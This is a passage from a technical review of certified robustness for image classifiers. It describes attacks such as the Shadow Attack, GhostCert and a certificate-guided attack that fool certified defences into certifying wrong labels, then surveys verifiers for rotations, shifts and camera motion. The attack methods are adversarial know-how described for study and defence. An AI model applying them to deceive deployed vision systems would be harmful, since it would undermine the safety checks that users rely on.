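| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

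On CIFAR-10, the attacked images have larger radii than the genuine ones at every noise level. The paper's text makes the same claim for ImageNet, but the figures contradict it at the two higher noise levels. Trying more than ten of the 999 wrong labels might have produced larger radii there.

CROWN-IBP, which Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked, has the same weakness as smoothing. It certifies ℓ∞ balls by interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with an interval and calculates, layer by layer, the range that every later number in the network can take. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The image gets a certificate if no other label can win within the final ranges.

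On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the attack obtained certificates for wrong labels on about 33 per cent of images, averaged over the networks tested. The same networks gave a certified correct label to only 28 to 29 per cent of unaltered images. At 2/255, the paper's text puts the attack's success rate at roughly 15 per cent, but its table implies 46 to 50 per cent.

### Smaller changes with GhostCert

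The Shadow Attack makes fairly large changes, which a careful observer might spot. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, obtained large radii for wrong labels with smaller changes. Their attack, GhostCert, segments the image into natural regions, picks the five that best match the areas that most influence the classifier, and runs PGD on those alone, using noisy copies and an ℓ2 budget between 2 and 10. In a test on 20 images with a budget of 10, the attack succeeded 90 per cent of the time with these regions and 45 per cent with five random ones.

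In one example from Vo and colleagues, a correctly classified photograph has a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changes the photograph by 13.28 in ℓ2 norm and obtains a certified radius of 1.14 for a wrong label. GhostCert changes it by 4 and obtains 1.23. Vo and colleagues certified with 1,000 noisy copies, and 1.23 is the largest radius possible at σ = 0.5 when all 1,000 receive the same label. Every noisy copy of GhostCert's version therefore appears to have received the wrong label.

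A change of norm 4, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by about 2.6 steps out of 255, and a change of norm 13.28 alters each by about 8.7 steps. Shifting the full-height black-and-white edge in such an image by 0.15 pixel has a norm of about 4, and shifting it by half a pixel has a norm of about 13. Both attacks add values to the pixels without moving anything in the image, but the formula for the radius depends only on the votes around the final image, so a deformed image could also receive a large radius for a wrong label.

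These attacks are consistent with the theorem. In the example, one ball of radius 0.40 surrounds the original photograph and another of radius 1.23 surrounds the altered one. The centres are 4 apart, which is more than the sum of the radii, 1.63, so the balls don't overlap and both certificates can be valid. An attacker who wants a radius of 1.23 for a wrong label must change this photograph by at least 1.63.

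GhostCert also worked against stronger defences. Against a voting ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks at σ = 0.25, it succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time when any wrong label would do, compared with about 40 per cent for the Shadow Attack. When the attacker needed one particular label, GhostCert succeeded over 80 per cent of the time and the Shadow Attack just over 20 per cent.

DensePure, a repeated-denoising method, had the highest certified accuracies in the earlier comparison. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded against DensePure on 30 to 100 per cent of images, depending on the budget, while the Shadow Attack and a fixed-budget version succeeded on 30 to 65 per cent. GhostCert's radii were comparable to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller.

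GhostCert's success rates for attacks that accept any wrong label may overstate how often it obtained a false certificate. The paper's main text defines success as misclassification, but an appendix counts as a success every image that the defence did not certify with its original label, which could include images on which the defence abstained. The rates for attacks that target a particular label don't have this problem, because success there requires a certificate for that label.

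An attacker may also benefit from abstentions. With a budget of 2 and σ = 0.5, GhostCert's targeted attacks made a single smoothed ResNet-50 abstain on 84 per cent of images. When the model abstains, the user gets no answer, even though the attack has failed to produce a false one.

In a user study, participants judged GhostCert's images more natural than the Shadow Attack's in 74 per cent of their choices at a budget of 2 and in 62 per cent at a budget of 10. This ranks the two attacks by naturalness, but it doesn't show whether people would notice GhostCert's changes or how they would label the images.

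### What a recipient can infer

Someone who receives an image with a certified radius R can conclude only that, if an attacker changed the image by less than R, the classifier would have given the original the same label. The certificate gives no guarantee about the original if the change was larger. To use the certificate, the recipient therefore needs an independent reason to believe that the change was smaller than R.

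A small radius is also weak evidence of tampering. The ImageNet averages at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 suggest that a threshold might catch some Shadow Attack images, but GhostCert often matched or exceeded the original radius at σ = 0.5. Many genuine images also have small radii because they are hard to classify. Cullen and colleagues therefore regard a missing certificate as the only reliable signal a user can act on.

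Certificates can even help an attacker find adversarial images. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses the certified radius to set its step length. If the current image has a radius of 0.5 for the correct label, no step shorter than 0.5 can change the label, so the attack takes a longer one. Once it finds a misclassified image, it uses the radius of the wrong label to move back toward the original. If the misclassified image is at distance 2.0 from the original and has a radius of 0.3, the attack can move it almost 0.3 closer without losing the wrong label.

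The paper reports that this approach reduced the median size of the change by more than 10 per cent compared with other attacks, although it succeeded on fewer ImageNet images than PGD. The paper recommends keeping certificates and vote shares confidential. This can slow an attacker who relies on the system's published outputs, but an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the radii without them.

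### When the ball contains another class

A larger certified radius is not always better, because the correct label may change within that radius. Suppose a stroke four pixels long and two pixels thick would close the open top of a handwritten 4 and turn it into a 9. Drawing the stroke changes eight pixels from black to white, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is √8 ≈ 2.8. If the 4 has a valid certificate of radius 3, the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel the 9 as a 4.

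The closed figure is an invariance example, an input whose correct label has changed but the model's prediction has not. It is the reverse of an adversarial example. In a photograph, the lamp of a distant traffic light might cover only four pixels. The change from pure red to pure green in those pixels also has an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. A classifier that has to tell "stop" from "go" shouldn't have a certificate of radius 3 for this image.

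An ℓ∞ ball can cause the same problem with faint marks. If a pencil stroke is 0.3 brighter than its background, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can erase it completely, however long it is. The same budget can't remove a full-contrast stroke, so whether a given radius is too large depends on the image.

Certified accuracy doesn't count these errors, because it is calculated as if the correct label were the same throughout the ball. If the certificate for the 4 grows from radius 2 to radius 3, certified accuracy at radius 3 rises, even though the classifier now provably mislabels an image that a person would read as a 9.

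Cullen and colleagues' position paper gives an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same class with a vote share of 0.75 for every possible image. Every prediction gets a certificate, even though none depends on the image. The usual benchmark would reveal the problem, because certified accuracy would be only 10 per cent on a test set with ten equally common classes, but a user who saw only the certificates would not know.

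Real classifiers can be too constant in a milder way. Ghiasi and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier that had also undergone adversarial training. At σ = 0.5, its average certified radius on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 0.60, compared with 0.47 without that training. They suggest that the increase may come from excessive invariance, in which case the classifier had also become less sensitive to changes that matter. Their measurements don't test this explanation. Testing it would require people to label images from inside the certified balls, especially near the edges. The Shadow Attack still worked on this classifier, and the images it produced had an average certified radius of 0.65.

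### Whether certificates add security

Cullen and colleagues argue in the position paper that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security and may even harm it. They are partly concerned with how people understand the word "guarantee". An organisation that believes its model is immune to adversarial examples may neglect other precautions, such as monitoring or human review. They call for research on how claims of certified robustness affect users' expectations, so the extent of any misplaced trust is still an open question.

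They also say that a radius means little without context. An ℓ2 ball of radius 2 may contain many genuine images of other classes in one dataset and none in another. They want researchers to compare methods by computation time, memory use and performance on data that resemble the intended use, since results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not carry over.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but think the likely misunderstandings outweigh the benefit. They also accept that the guarantee holds against any attacker known to stay within the certified ball. The value of a certificate therefore depends on how well that ball matches the threat.

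A pixel-norm certificate can fully cover some ordinary changes to an image, such as rounding intensities to whole steps when saving a file. Rounding changes each value by at most half a step out of 255, so the ℓ2 norm of the change on a 224 × 224 colour image is at most about 0.76. A certificate with a larger radius proves that rounding can't change the label, whatever the image shows. Pixel-norm certificates of practical size give no comparable assurance about a slight tilt of the camera.

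### Certificates for multimodal and robot models

Newer certificates apply to larger systems, but many keep the same kind of set. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies the image encoders that vision-language models use. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, which the rest of the model processes. The smoothed encoder averages the features of many noisy copies of the image. The certificate gives a minimum cosine similarity between the smoothed features of the attacked image and the original features of the clean one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

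Let s be the average cosine similarity between the features of the clean image and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + s)/2. For any additive change with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the similarity is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.9, S is 0.95 and the similarity stays above 0.5 up to a radius of about 0.49. Xia and colleagues added small networks before and after the encoder to make it more stable under noise. With these networks and σ = 0.5, the average radius for a similarity of 0.5 was 0.455 for CLIP, 0.514 for SigLIP 2 and 0.363 for EVA-CLIP.

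A similarity of 0.5 between the attacked and clean features is not enough to guarantee that the label stays the same. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with the correct caption and 0.20 with the closest rival, and the two captions have a similarity of 0.7. By Xia and colleagues' formula for choosing the best caption, the attacked and clean features must then have a similarity of more than 0.99. In the example above, the guarantee is only 0.9 even when ε is zero, so the choice of caption would have no certificate at any ε.

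Xia and colleagues certified several encoders, including CLIP ViT-L/14. Hu and colleagues fooled a model of the same design with simulated wrinkles, which the certificate doesn't cover. A radius of 0.455 allows a sharp, full-height edge to move by about 0.02 pixel. The wrinkles' shading alone would exceed that radius many times over, since darkening a mid-grey colour image by a tenth changes it by about 19 in ℓ2 norm.

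*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers simultaneous changes to an image and its accompanying text. The image can change within an ℓ2 ball, and the text can change in a limited number of tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes. One application is a filter that flags harmful combinations of image and text, even when each is harmless by itself. Separate certificates for the two parts wouldn't be enough, because an attacker could stay within both limits and still change the joint decision.

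Some multimodal certificates use other perturbation sets. Delattre and colleagues describe MMCert, which covers attacks that add, delete or modify a limited number of basic elements in each input, and COMMIT, which covers geometric transformations in systems that combine several sensors.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The attacker may replace everything within one region of at most P × P pixels in each camera view, for example with a printed patch. Because this set of allowed attacks is defined by area, the pixels inside the region can change by any amount.

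CertVLA covers parts of the image with square masks. If the masks are 75 pixels wide and start every 38 pixels, any patch up to 38 pixels wide lies entirely under at least one of them. The system calculates the robot's action with one mask in place, then adds each possible second mask in turn. It accepts the action only if every second mask leaves it nearly unchanged. Since at least one of those masks hides the whole patch, the accepted action must be close to one that the patch could not have influenced. The system certifies a task only if every decision in it passes this check.

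Lu and colleagues set the tolerance for "nearly unchanged" from recordings without attacks. In their main tests, they chose it so that at least half of all unattacked tasks should pass. A looser tolerance would certify more tasks but allow larger deviations. The certificate guarantees that actions stay within the tolerance, so it guarantees success only if such actions always complete the task.

In simulation, 61.75 to 94 per cent of tasks under patch attack were both successful and certified, depending on the model. On a real robot, the patch reduced successes from nine out of ten to four. The defence raised that to six, three of which were certified. With only ten trials, the robot figures are rough.

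A patch certificate covers any change to the pixels inside a single patch of limited size. This includes a warp that stays within the patch, such as a small crease in a label. Tilting the camera moves almost every pixel in the view, so the change does not fit in a patch of that size and the certificate does not cover it.

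## Certifying deformations by bounding every deformed image

A certificate for a deformation must cover infinitely many images, such as a photograph rotated by every angle from −10 to 10 degrees. One approach is to enclose all these images in a simpler set and prove that the network gives the correct label everywhere in that set.

The user chooses an image and a range of deformation parameters. For each pixel, a program called a verifier computes a lower and an upper bound that hold for every deformation in the range. It then passes the bounds through the network layer by layer, as CROWN-IBP does for pixel noise, and certifies the image if no other label can score highest within the output bounds. Unlike a certificate from randomised smoothing, this one has no chance of being wrong, and it applies to the original network instead of a smoothed version.

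### One pixel beside an edge

The earlier image has a black left half and a white right half. In one row, A is the last black pixel and B is the first white one. The deformation shifts the image horizontally, so each pixel takes its value from the point s pixels to its right, where s is between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Offset s | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
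| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The interval for A is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the interval for B is 0.5 to 1. All other pixels in the row keep their values.

These intervals are correct for each pixel separately, but together they allow images that no shift produces. For example, they allow A and B to both be 0.5, although A reaches 0.5 only at an offset of 0.5 and B only at −0.5. They also allow different values in each of the 224 rows, which would make the edge ragged, whereas a real shift moves every row equally. If shifts of up to one pixel in either direction are allowed, both intervals run from 0 to 1, and the set even contains an image with A white and B black.

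Suppose a network reports an edge if B − A is more than 0.25. Under shifts of up to half a pixel, B − A never falls below 0.5, so the network is always right. The intervals only show that B − A is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the proof fails.

### Bounds that depend on the parameter

The proof succeeds if the bounds record how A and B change with the shift. For every s in the range,

A ≤ 0.25 + 0.5s and B ≥ 0.75 + 0.5s.

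Subtracting the first bound from the second cancels s and gives B − A ≥ 0.5, which is the true minimum.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader et al., 2019) introduced DeepG, a system that computes such linear bounds for rotations, shifts, scaling, shearing and their combinations. NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, described DeepG as apparently the first system that could verify non-trivial combinations of these transformations.

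*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepG finds its lines. DeepG samples some parameter values and fits a line that is at or below the pixel's value at all of them, with the smallest possible average gap. If it samples pixel A at the offsets −0.5, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the best line is 0.125 + 0.5s. But at s = 0 this line gives 0.125 and A is 0, so the line isn't yet a valid lower bound.

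DeepG therefore has to lower the line. To find how far, it computes a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change. In this example the limit is 0.5 per pixel of shift. At the middle of the range the gap is −0.125, and no other offset is more than half a pixel away, so the gap can't fall below −0.125 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.375. Splitting the range into halves gives a tighter limit. The gap at the middle of each half is 0, and no offset is more than a quarter of a pixel from the nearer middle, so the gap can't fall below −0.125. Lowering the line by 0.125 gives 0.5s, which lies on or below A's value everywhere.

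In a real image, the pixel's value follows a more complicated curve. DeepG keeps splitting the part of the range with the lowest limit until the correction reaches a chosen precision. It repeats the procedure for the upper bound and for every pixel.

PWL, a later extension of DeepG, uses several lines for each bound. Its lower bound is the highest of its lines at each point. For pixel A, the higher of the lines 0 and s matches the true value exactly. The upper bound is the lowest of several lines at each point, so it can only bend downward and can't follow A's curve, which bends upward.

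### The transformation as an extra layer

Semantify-NN, another early system, places the transformation in front of the network as extra layers. The combined network takes the angle or shift as input, and the extra layers compute the source position and interpolated value of every pixel. A verifier designed for pixel noise can then bound the whole calculation from the angle or shift to the label.

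The verifier bounds each sine, cosine and product separately, so the errors build up. For example, as the rotation angle goes from 0 to 10 degrees, the source position of the pixel at (70, 70), measured from the centre, moves along an arc about 17 pixels long. With separate intervals for the sine and cosine, the verifier can only place it within a rectangle about 13 pixels on each side, which contains about 175 pixels. The bounds have to allow for any very bright or very dark pixel in that rectangle, even if the arc never passes near it.

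Splitting the range reduces this problem. For a rotation from 0 to 1 degree, the rectangle is only about 1.2 pixels on each side. The verifier certifies the full range if it succeeds on all ten one-degree pieces. Each piece includes every angle between its ends, so this covers angles that testing ten individual angles would miss.

### Passing the bounds through the network

The network is a second source of error. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight-line upper bound rises from 0 to 1, so it gives 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. Fast verifiers such as DeepPoly and CROWN introduce this kind of error at each unit whose input could be either positive or negative, and the error accumulates in later layers.

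An exact verifier treats the two linear pieces of each ReLU as separate cases. Methods such as mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) search these cases and can rule out many combinations at once. But the number of combinations doubles with every undecided ReLU, so in the worst case the search may run out of time.

Certified training includes the bounds in the training objective, so the network learns weights that keep them tight. It computes the loss from a lower bound on the correct label's score and upper bounds on the other labels' scores, rather than from the scores of one attacked image. For rotations and similar changes, training can use small, randomly chosen parts of the parameter range, because bounds over the full range are often too loose to help.

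### Certificates for dense displacement fields

Ruoss and colleagues give every pixel its own range of source positions, because a dense field has no angle or other parameter that links all the pixels. If δ limits the horizontal and vertical offsets separately, this range is a square with sides of length 2δ. The pixel grid divides the square into parts, and the lowest and highest values lie at corners of these parts because bilinear interpolation is linear along any horizontal or vertical line between pixels. If δ limits the length of the offset instead, the range is a disc, and finding the extreme values requires solving an equation of degree four.

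If each pixel in a greyscale image can move independently, any combination of values within these intervals comes from some displacement field. The intervals become loose only when neighbouring offsets have to be similar.

Suppose pixels A and B in the edge example now have separate offsets s_A and s_B. The earlier linear bounds give

B − A ≥ 0.5 − 0.5(s_A − s_B).

Without a smoothness condition, the offsets can differ by 1, so the bound is 0, the same as with intervals. If neighbouring offsets differ by at most γ = 0.1, the bound rises to 0.45, which is enough to certify the edge detector. The linear bounds therefore work only in combination with the limit on neighbouring offsets. For a full network, Ruoss and colleagues put the bounds for all pixels and the limits for all neighbours into a linear program and solve it for the lowest value consistent with them.

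The tests used 100 images from each dataset. The table gives certified rates, where δ is the limit on each coordinate. The MNIST network received adversarial training on displacement fields, and the CIFAR-10 network received certified training against pixel noise.

| δ (pixels) | Limit γ | MNIST, DeepPoly | MNIST, MILP | CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | CIFAR-10, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 51% | 97% | 40% | 47% |
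| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78% | 98% | 45% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 92% | 98% | 53% | 71% |
| 0.4 | none | 6% | 89% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 40% | 91% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 77% | 99% | 37% | 69% |
| 0.5 | none | 0% | 76% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% | 85% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 35% | 89% | 27% | 53% |

Requiring smoothness raises the rates considerably, partly because the linear program excludes impossible images and partly because the certificate covers fewer deformations. At γ = 0.001, neighbouring offsets are almost identical, so on these small images the field is close to a shift of the whole picture.

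The CIFAR-10 figures are presumably shares of the correctly classified images. They can't be certified accuracies, because the network classifies only 42.6 per cent of clean test images correctly. On that reading, a rate of 71 per cent would correspond to a certified accuracy of about 30 per cent.

The certified displacements are also small. In a test on another MNIST network, with a limit on the length of the offsets but no γ, the MILP verifier certified 74 per cent of images at δ = 0.5 but only 13 per cent at δ = 0.9. The longest displacement in ADef's successful attacks on undefended MNIST networks averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels.

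Without a limit on γ, DeepPoly took about one second per image on the MNIST network in the table and less than a second on the CIFAR-10 network. With a limit, it usually took 8 to 12 seconds on MNIST and 93 to 201 seconds on CIFAR-10. The MILP verifier averaged up to about seven minutes per CIFAR-10 image. A larger CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet with 108,000 units, had a clean accuracy of only 27.7 per cent. On that network, setting γ = 0.1 at δ = 0.4 raised the certification rate with MILP from 87 to 89 per cent and the average time from 446 to 1,168 seconds.

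Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods for rotations, because rotations require values of δ and γ that their own method can't handle. They attribute the large γ to a singularity at the centre of rotation, but a one-degree rotation requires a γ of only 0.02, so the main obstacle is δ. For a 28 × 28 digit, δ must be about 0.24 for a one-degree rotation and about 2.6 for a 10-degree rotation.

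### What certified training changes

Ruoss and colleagues also tested an MNIST network of the same design that had undergone certified training against pixel noise. At δ = 0.4 with no smoothness limit, DeepPoly certified 74 per cent of images for this network but only 6 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The MILP verifier certified 76 per cent for the network with certified training and 89 per cent for the adversarially trained one.

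The adversarially trained network was therefore more robust to these fields, and its clean accuracy was higher, at 97.5 per cent compared with 94.5 for the network with certified training. In this comparison, certified training tightened the bounds, which made robustness much easier to prove with a fast verifier.

The results for rotations also depend on the training and verifier together. FGV, a fast tool, uses plain intervals and splits the parameter range into very small pieces. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues compared it with their own tool, Super-DeepG, on rotations of CIFAR-10 images by up to 10 degrees. On a network with certified training for geometric changes, both tools certified 63 per cent of images in about a second each. On a network without that training, FGV never exceeded 23 per cent, even with ten million pieces and 443 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG certified 65 per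 cent in 1.9 seconds.

### Super-DeepG

Super-DeepG, released in April 2026 by researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, produces the same kind of linear bounds as DeepG but calculates them differently. DeepG fits each pixel's line by running a separate optimisation program. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues prove that the best line must touch at least one sampled point, so Super-DeepG calculates the best line through each point and chooses among those lines. It also divides the parameter range into equal parts in advance instead of repeatedly splitting the worst part. A graphics processor can then handle all the pixels at once.

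The tests used networks with two convolutional layers for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. In every network, two fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones. The table gives results on the first 100 test images of each dataset and the average time per image.

| Images and deformation | Clean accuracy | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% in 211 s | 98% in 0.40 s |
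| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel along each axis | 99% | 98% in 461 s | 98% in 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% in 2,390 s | 65% in 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 79% | 69% in 248 s | 75% in 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing up to 2% | 72% | 69% in 278 s | 69% in 0.71 s |

For the MNIST rotations, the new tool is 526 times as fast as DeepG. Part of this gain comes from hardware, because DeepG can't use a graphics processor and ran on a CPU. DeepG also ran more slowly than in its original paper, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues attribute to their weaker processor and software set-up.

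Super-DeepG's speed makes finer splitting practical. With six-degree pieces, it certified 86 per cent of the MNIST digits, compared with PWL's published result of 91 per cent. With one-degree pieces, its simpler bounds were tight enough to certify every digit that the network classified correctly, which was 98 out of 100. This took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 28 for PWL.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues also tested TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. Their networks with certified geometric training had a clean accuracy of 26 to 27 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a network without geometric training.

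| Deformation | With geometric training: FGV | With geometric training: Super-DeepG | Without: FGV | Without: Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 5° | 13.1% | 13.0% | 10% | 18% |
| Scaling up to 2% | 15.2% | 15.9% | 35% | 36% |
| Shearing up to 2% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 47% | 48% |

On the network without geometric training, Super-DeepG took three to four seconds per image. FGV ran out of memory with smaller pieces for rotation. The rotation range is the most demanding of the three, since turning a 64 × 64 image by 5 degrees moves its corners by about 3.9 pixels, while scaling it by 2 per cent moves them by less than one pixel.

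The last two columns come from only 100 images, so the 18 per cent could easily be off by seven points. Even so, the network without geometric training had higher clean accuracy and more than twice the certified accuracy for scaling and shearing.

### Camera motion

Tilting a camera usually changes the perspective as well as rotating the picture. Durand, Gariel and colleagues extended PWL to changes in perspective in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (May 2026). They write each pixel's value as a formula in the camera's position and angles, then calculate how fast the value can change.

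The formula contains a division, so the rate of change is unbounded if the divisor reaches zero. For yaw, which turns the camera left or right, this happened only beyond 72 degrees in the tests. The method works for smaller ranges and uses two lines for each bound. It passes the results to Venus, a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP).

Durand and colleagues tested networks from a yearly verification competition on 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a collection of German traffic signs). For movements measured in metres, they treated each image as a flat picture on the ground.

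| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll turns the image in its own plane, and sideways motion shears it in this set-up. Durand and colleagues suggest that the rates are higher for these two motions because training data often include such changes. The size of the movement probably matters too. The critical angle of 72 degrees implies a focal length about 1.5 times the image width, so a yaw or pitch of 5 degrees moves the centre of the picture by about 13 per cent of its width, or nearly four pixels for an MNIST digit. A 5-degree roll leaves the centre in place and moves the corners by less than two pixels.

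The rates also fall quickly as the range grows. For yaw on MNIST, the verifier certified 76 per cent of cases at 1 degree, 25 per cent at 5 degrees and none at 10. Durand and colleagues mention splitting the range as the usual remedy and, judging by the Super-DeepG results, splitting could raise the rates considerably.

### Why an uncertified image may still be safe

Failing to certify a case doesn't prove that the network fails on it, although Durand and colleagues describe the low certification rates as evidence that the networks are highly vulnerable to camera motion.

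The bounds in this study are tighter than interval bounds, but they still include images that no camera position produces. Even when the verifier is exact, the misclassified image it finds may be one of these.

The verifier may also run out of time. It did so in 178 of the 600 runs on the traffic signs, two on CIFAR-10 and none on MNIST. Verification took an average of 5,324 seconds for the traffic signs and 8 seconds for MNIST.

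To demonstrate a failure, a tester normally has to find a specific camera angle at which the network gives the wrong label. The one exception among the methods in this section is that of Ruoss and colleagues, when it is applied to greyscale images and dense fields without a smoothness limit. In that case, its intervals contain only images that an allowed field can produce, so if the MILP verifier finishes without certifying an image, an adversarial field must exist.

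Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. The classifier had no robust training. They certified 16 per cent of its test images for camera movements of up to 10 cm and 1 per cent for rotations of up to 1 degree. These figures are too low to support a safety case, but they don't measure how often the classifier would fail in flight.

### Controllers that act on images

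In a control system, an error can also affect what the camera sees next. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) studies neural networks that choose a simulated machine's next movement from an image of it. The goal is to find a region that contains every state the machine could reach.

The parts of a machine move differently, so a single transformation of the whole image isn't enough. In the Acrobot example, the machine has two linked arms. The first rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates about the end of the first and therefore also shifts. For each part, the method uses DeepG to bound the pixel values and a mask that records how much of each pixel the part covers, then combines the parts. For example, if a black arm covers between 20 and 60 per cent of a pixel on a white background, the pixel's value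 lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

The method passes these bounds through the controller to get a range of actions, and through the equations of motion to get a range of next states. It then repeats the process from that range. The ranges grow at every step because each one includes the error from the step before.

Estornell and colleagues tested their method on three standard simulations, using controllers with six fully connected layers and colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. The method gave useful ranges for several steps ahead. Bounding the image at the largest size took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for a pole balanced on a cart and 26 for Acrobot. The Acrobot ranges widened faster with larger images. This may be because larger images are harder to bound, or because each image size had its own controller and the controllers behaved differently.

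The method needs a correct model of the machine's motion and a scene that divides cleanly into known parts. A simulation provides both, but a real camera also records shadows, changing backgrounds and objects that the model leaves out.

### Network size, parameters and image processing

The networks in these studies are small. Ruoss and colleagues did not attempt ImageNet because ordinary ImageNet networks yielded no proofs and adversarially trained ones had very low certified accuracy. Bounding the deformations wasn't the obstacle, since computing the pixel intervals took at most 0.02 seconds per image and computing the linear bounds took about four minutes. Sampling-based certificates, by contrast, can handle ImageNet networks.

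The work grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At a typical setting, Super-DeepG splits the range of one parameter into about 250 parts to correct the bounds. At the same resolution, two parameters need about 62,500 parts, and the eight parameters of a homography need about 10¹⁹. The camera-motion study avoids this by varying one angle or distance at a time, so its certificates don't cover a camera that tilts and moves at once. Dense fields need no splitting, but only for displacements of less than a pixel.

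A certificate also depends on the interpolation used to compute the deformed image's pixel values. All these methods assume bilinear interpolation. With nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel, a shift of slightly more than half a pixel would make A jump from 0 to 1, whereas bilinear interpolation gives about 0.5. A certificate for the bilinear images wouldn't cover that jump.

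Certification also requires an assumption about what fills the parts of the deformed image that come from outside the original frame. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34 per cent of images with black borders and 42 per cent with borders that mirror or extend the picture. A real camera would show the surroundings, which may not match any of these borders.

The homography also requires a lens that introduces no distortion. The formula then holds for objects of any shape if the camera only rotates about its own centre, but if the camera changes position, the scene must be flat, with nothing in front of it.

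## Certifying deformations by randomising their parameters

Randomised smoothing works for larger networks than the methods in the previous section. For the Gaussian certificate, the program adds random noise to copies of the image. If it rotates the copies at random instead, the same kind of argument gives a guarantee in degrees of rotation.

### Votes over a range of angles

Suppose a program makes many copies of a photograph, rotates each by an angle drawn uniformly at random between −10 and 10 degrees, and runs the network on all of them. The network labels 90 per cent of the copies "cat" and 10 per cent "dog", so the smoothed classifier returns "cat".

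An attacker now rotates the photograph by 5 degrees. The random angles, measured from the original photograph, then run from −5 to 15 degrees, and three quarters of that range overlaps the old one. In the worst case, all the angles lost from the old range produced "cat" and all the new ones produce "dog". The share for "cat" then falls from 90 to 65 per cent, and the share for "dog" rises from 10 to 35. At 8 degrees, 40 per cent of the range is new, and the worst case is a tie. Therefore, no rotation of less than 8 degrees in either direction can change the label.

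In DeformRS, Alfarra and colleagues prove the general rule for any parameterised deformation. Let ξ be the attacker's change to the parameters, and let pA and pB again be the shares of the top class and the runner-up. If the noise on each parameter is uniform between −λ and λ, the label stays the same as long as

|ξ₁| + |ξ₂| + … ≤ λ (pA − pB).

With λ = 10 degrees, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this gives the 8 degrees of the example. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the condition is

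‖ξ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is the pixel certificate's formula with parameters in place of pixel values. For σ = 10 degrees and the same shares, it gives 12.8 degrees. Uniform noise cannot certify more than λ, even if the vote is unanimous.

Neither formula contains the number of pixels or the contrast of the image. Shifting a sharp edge by one pixel changes the image a lot in pixel norm, but changes the shift parameter by only 1.

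### Certified accuracy of DeformRS

Alfarra and colleagues trained networks on randomly rotated images and certified them using 100,000 randomly rotated copies of each image. The table gives certified accuracy for rotations up to each angle.

| Images | Noise range | 0° | 10° | 30° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±54° | 98.3% | 97.9% | 96.8% | beyond the range |
| CIFAR-10 | ±54° | 93.1% | 91.8% | 87.8% | beyond the range |
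| ImageNet | ±108° | 40.0% | 39.0% | 34.8% | 23.0% |

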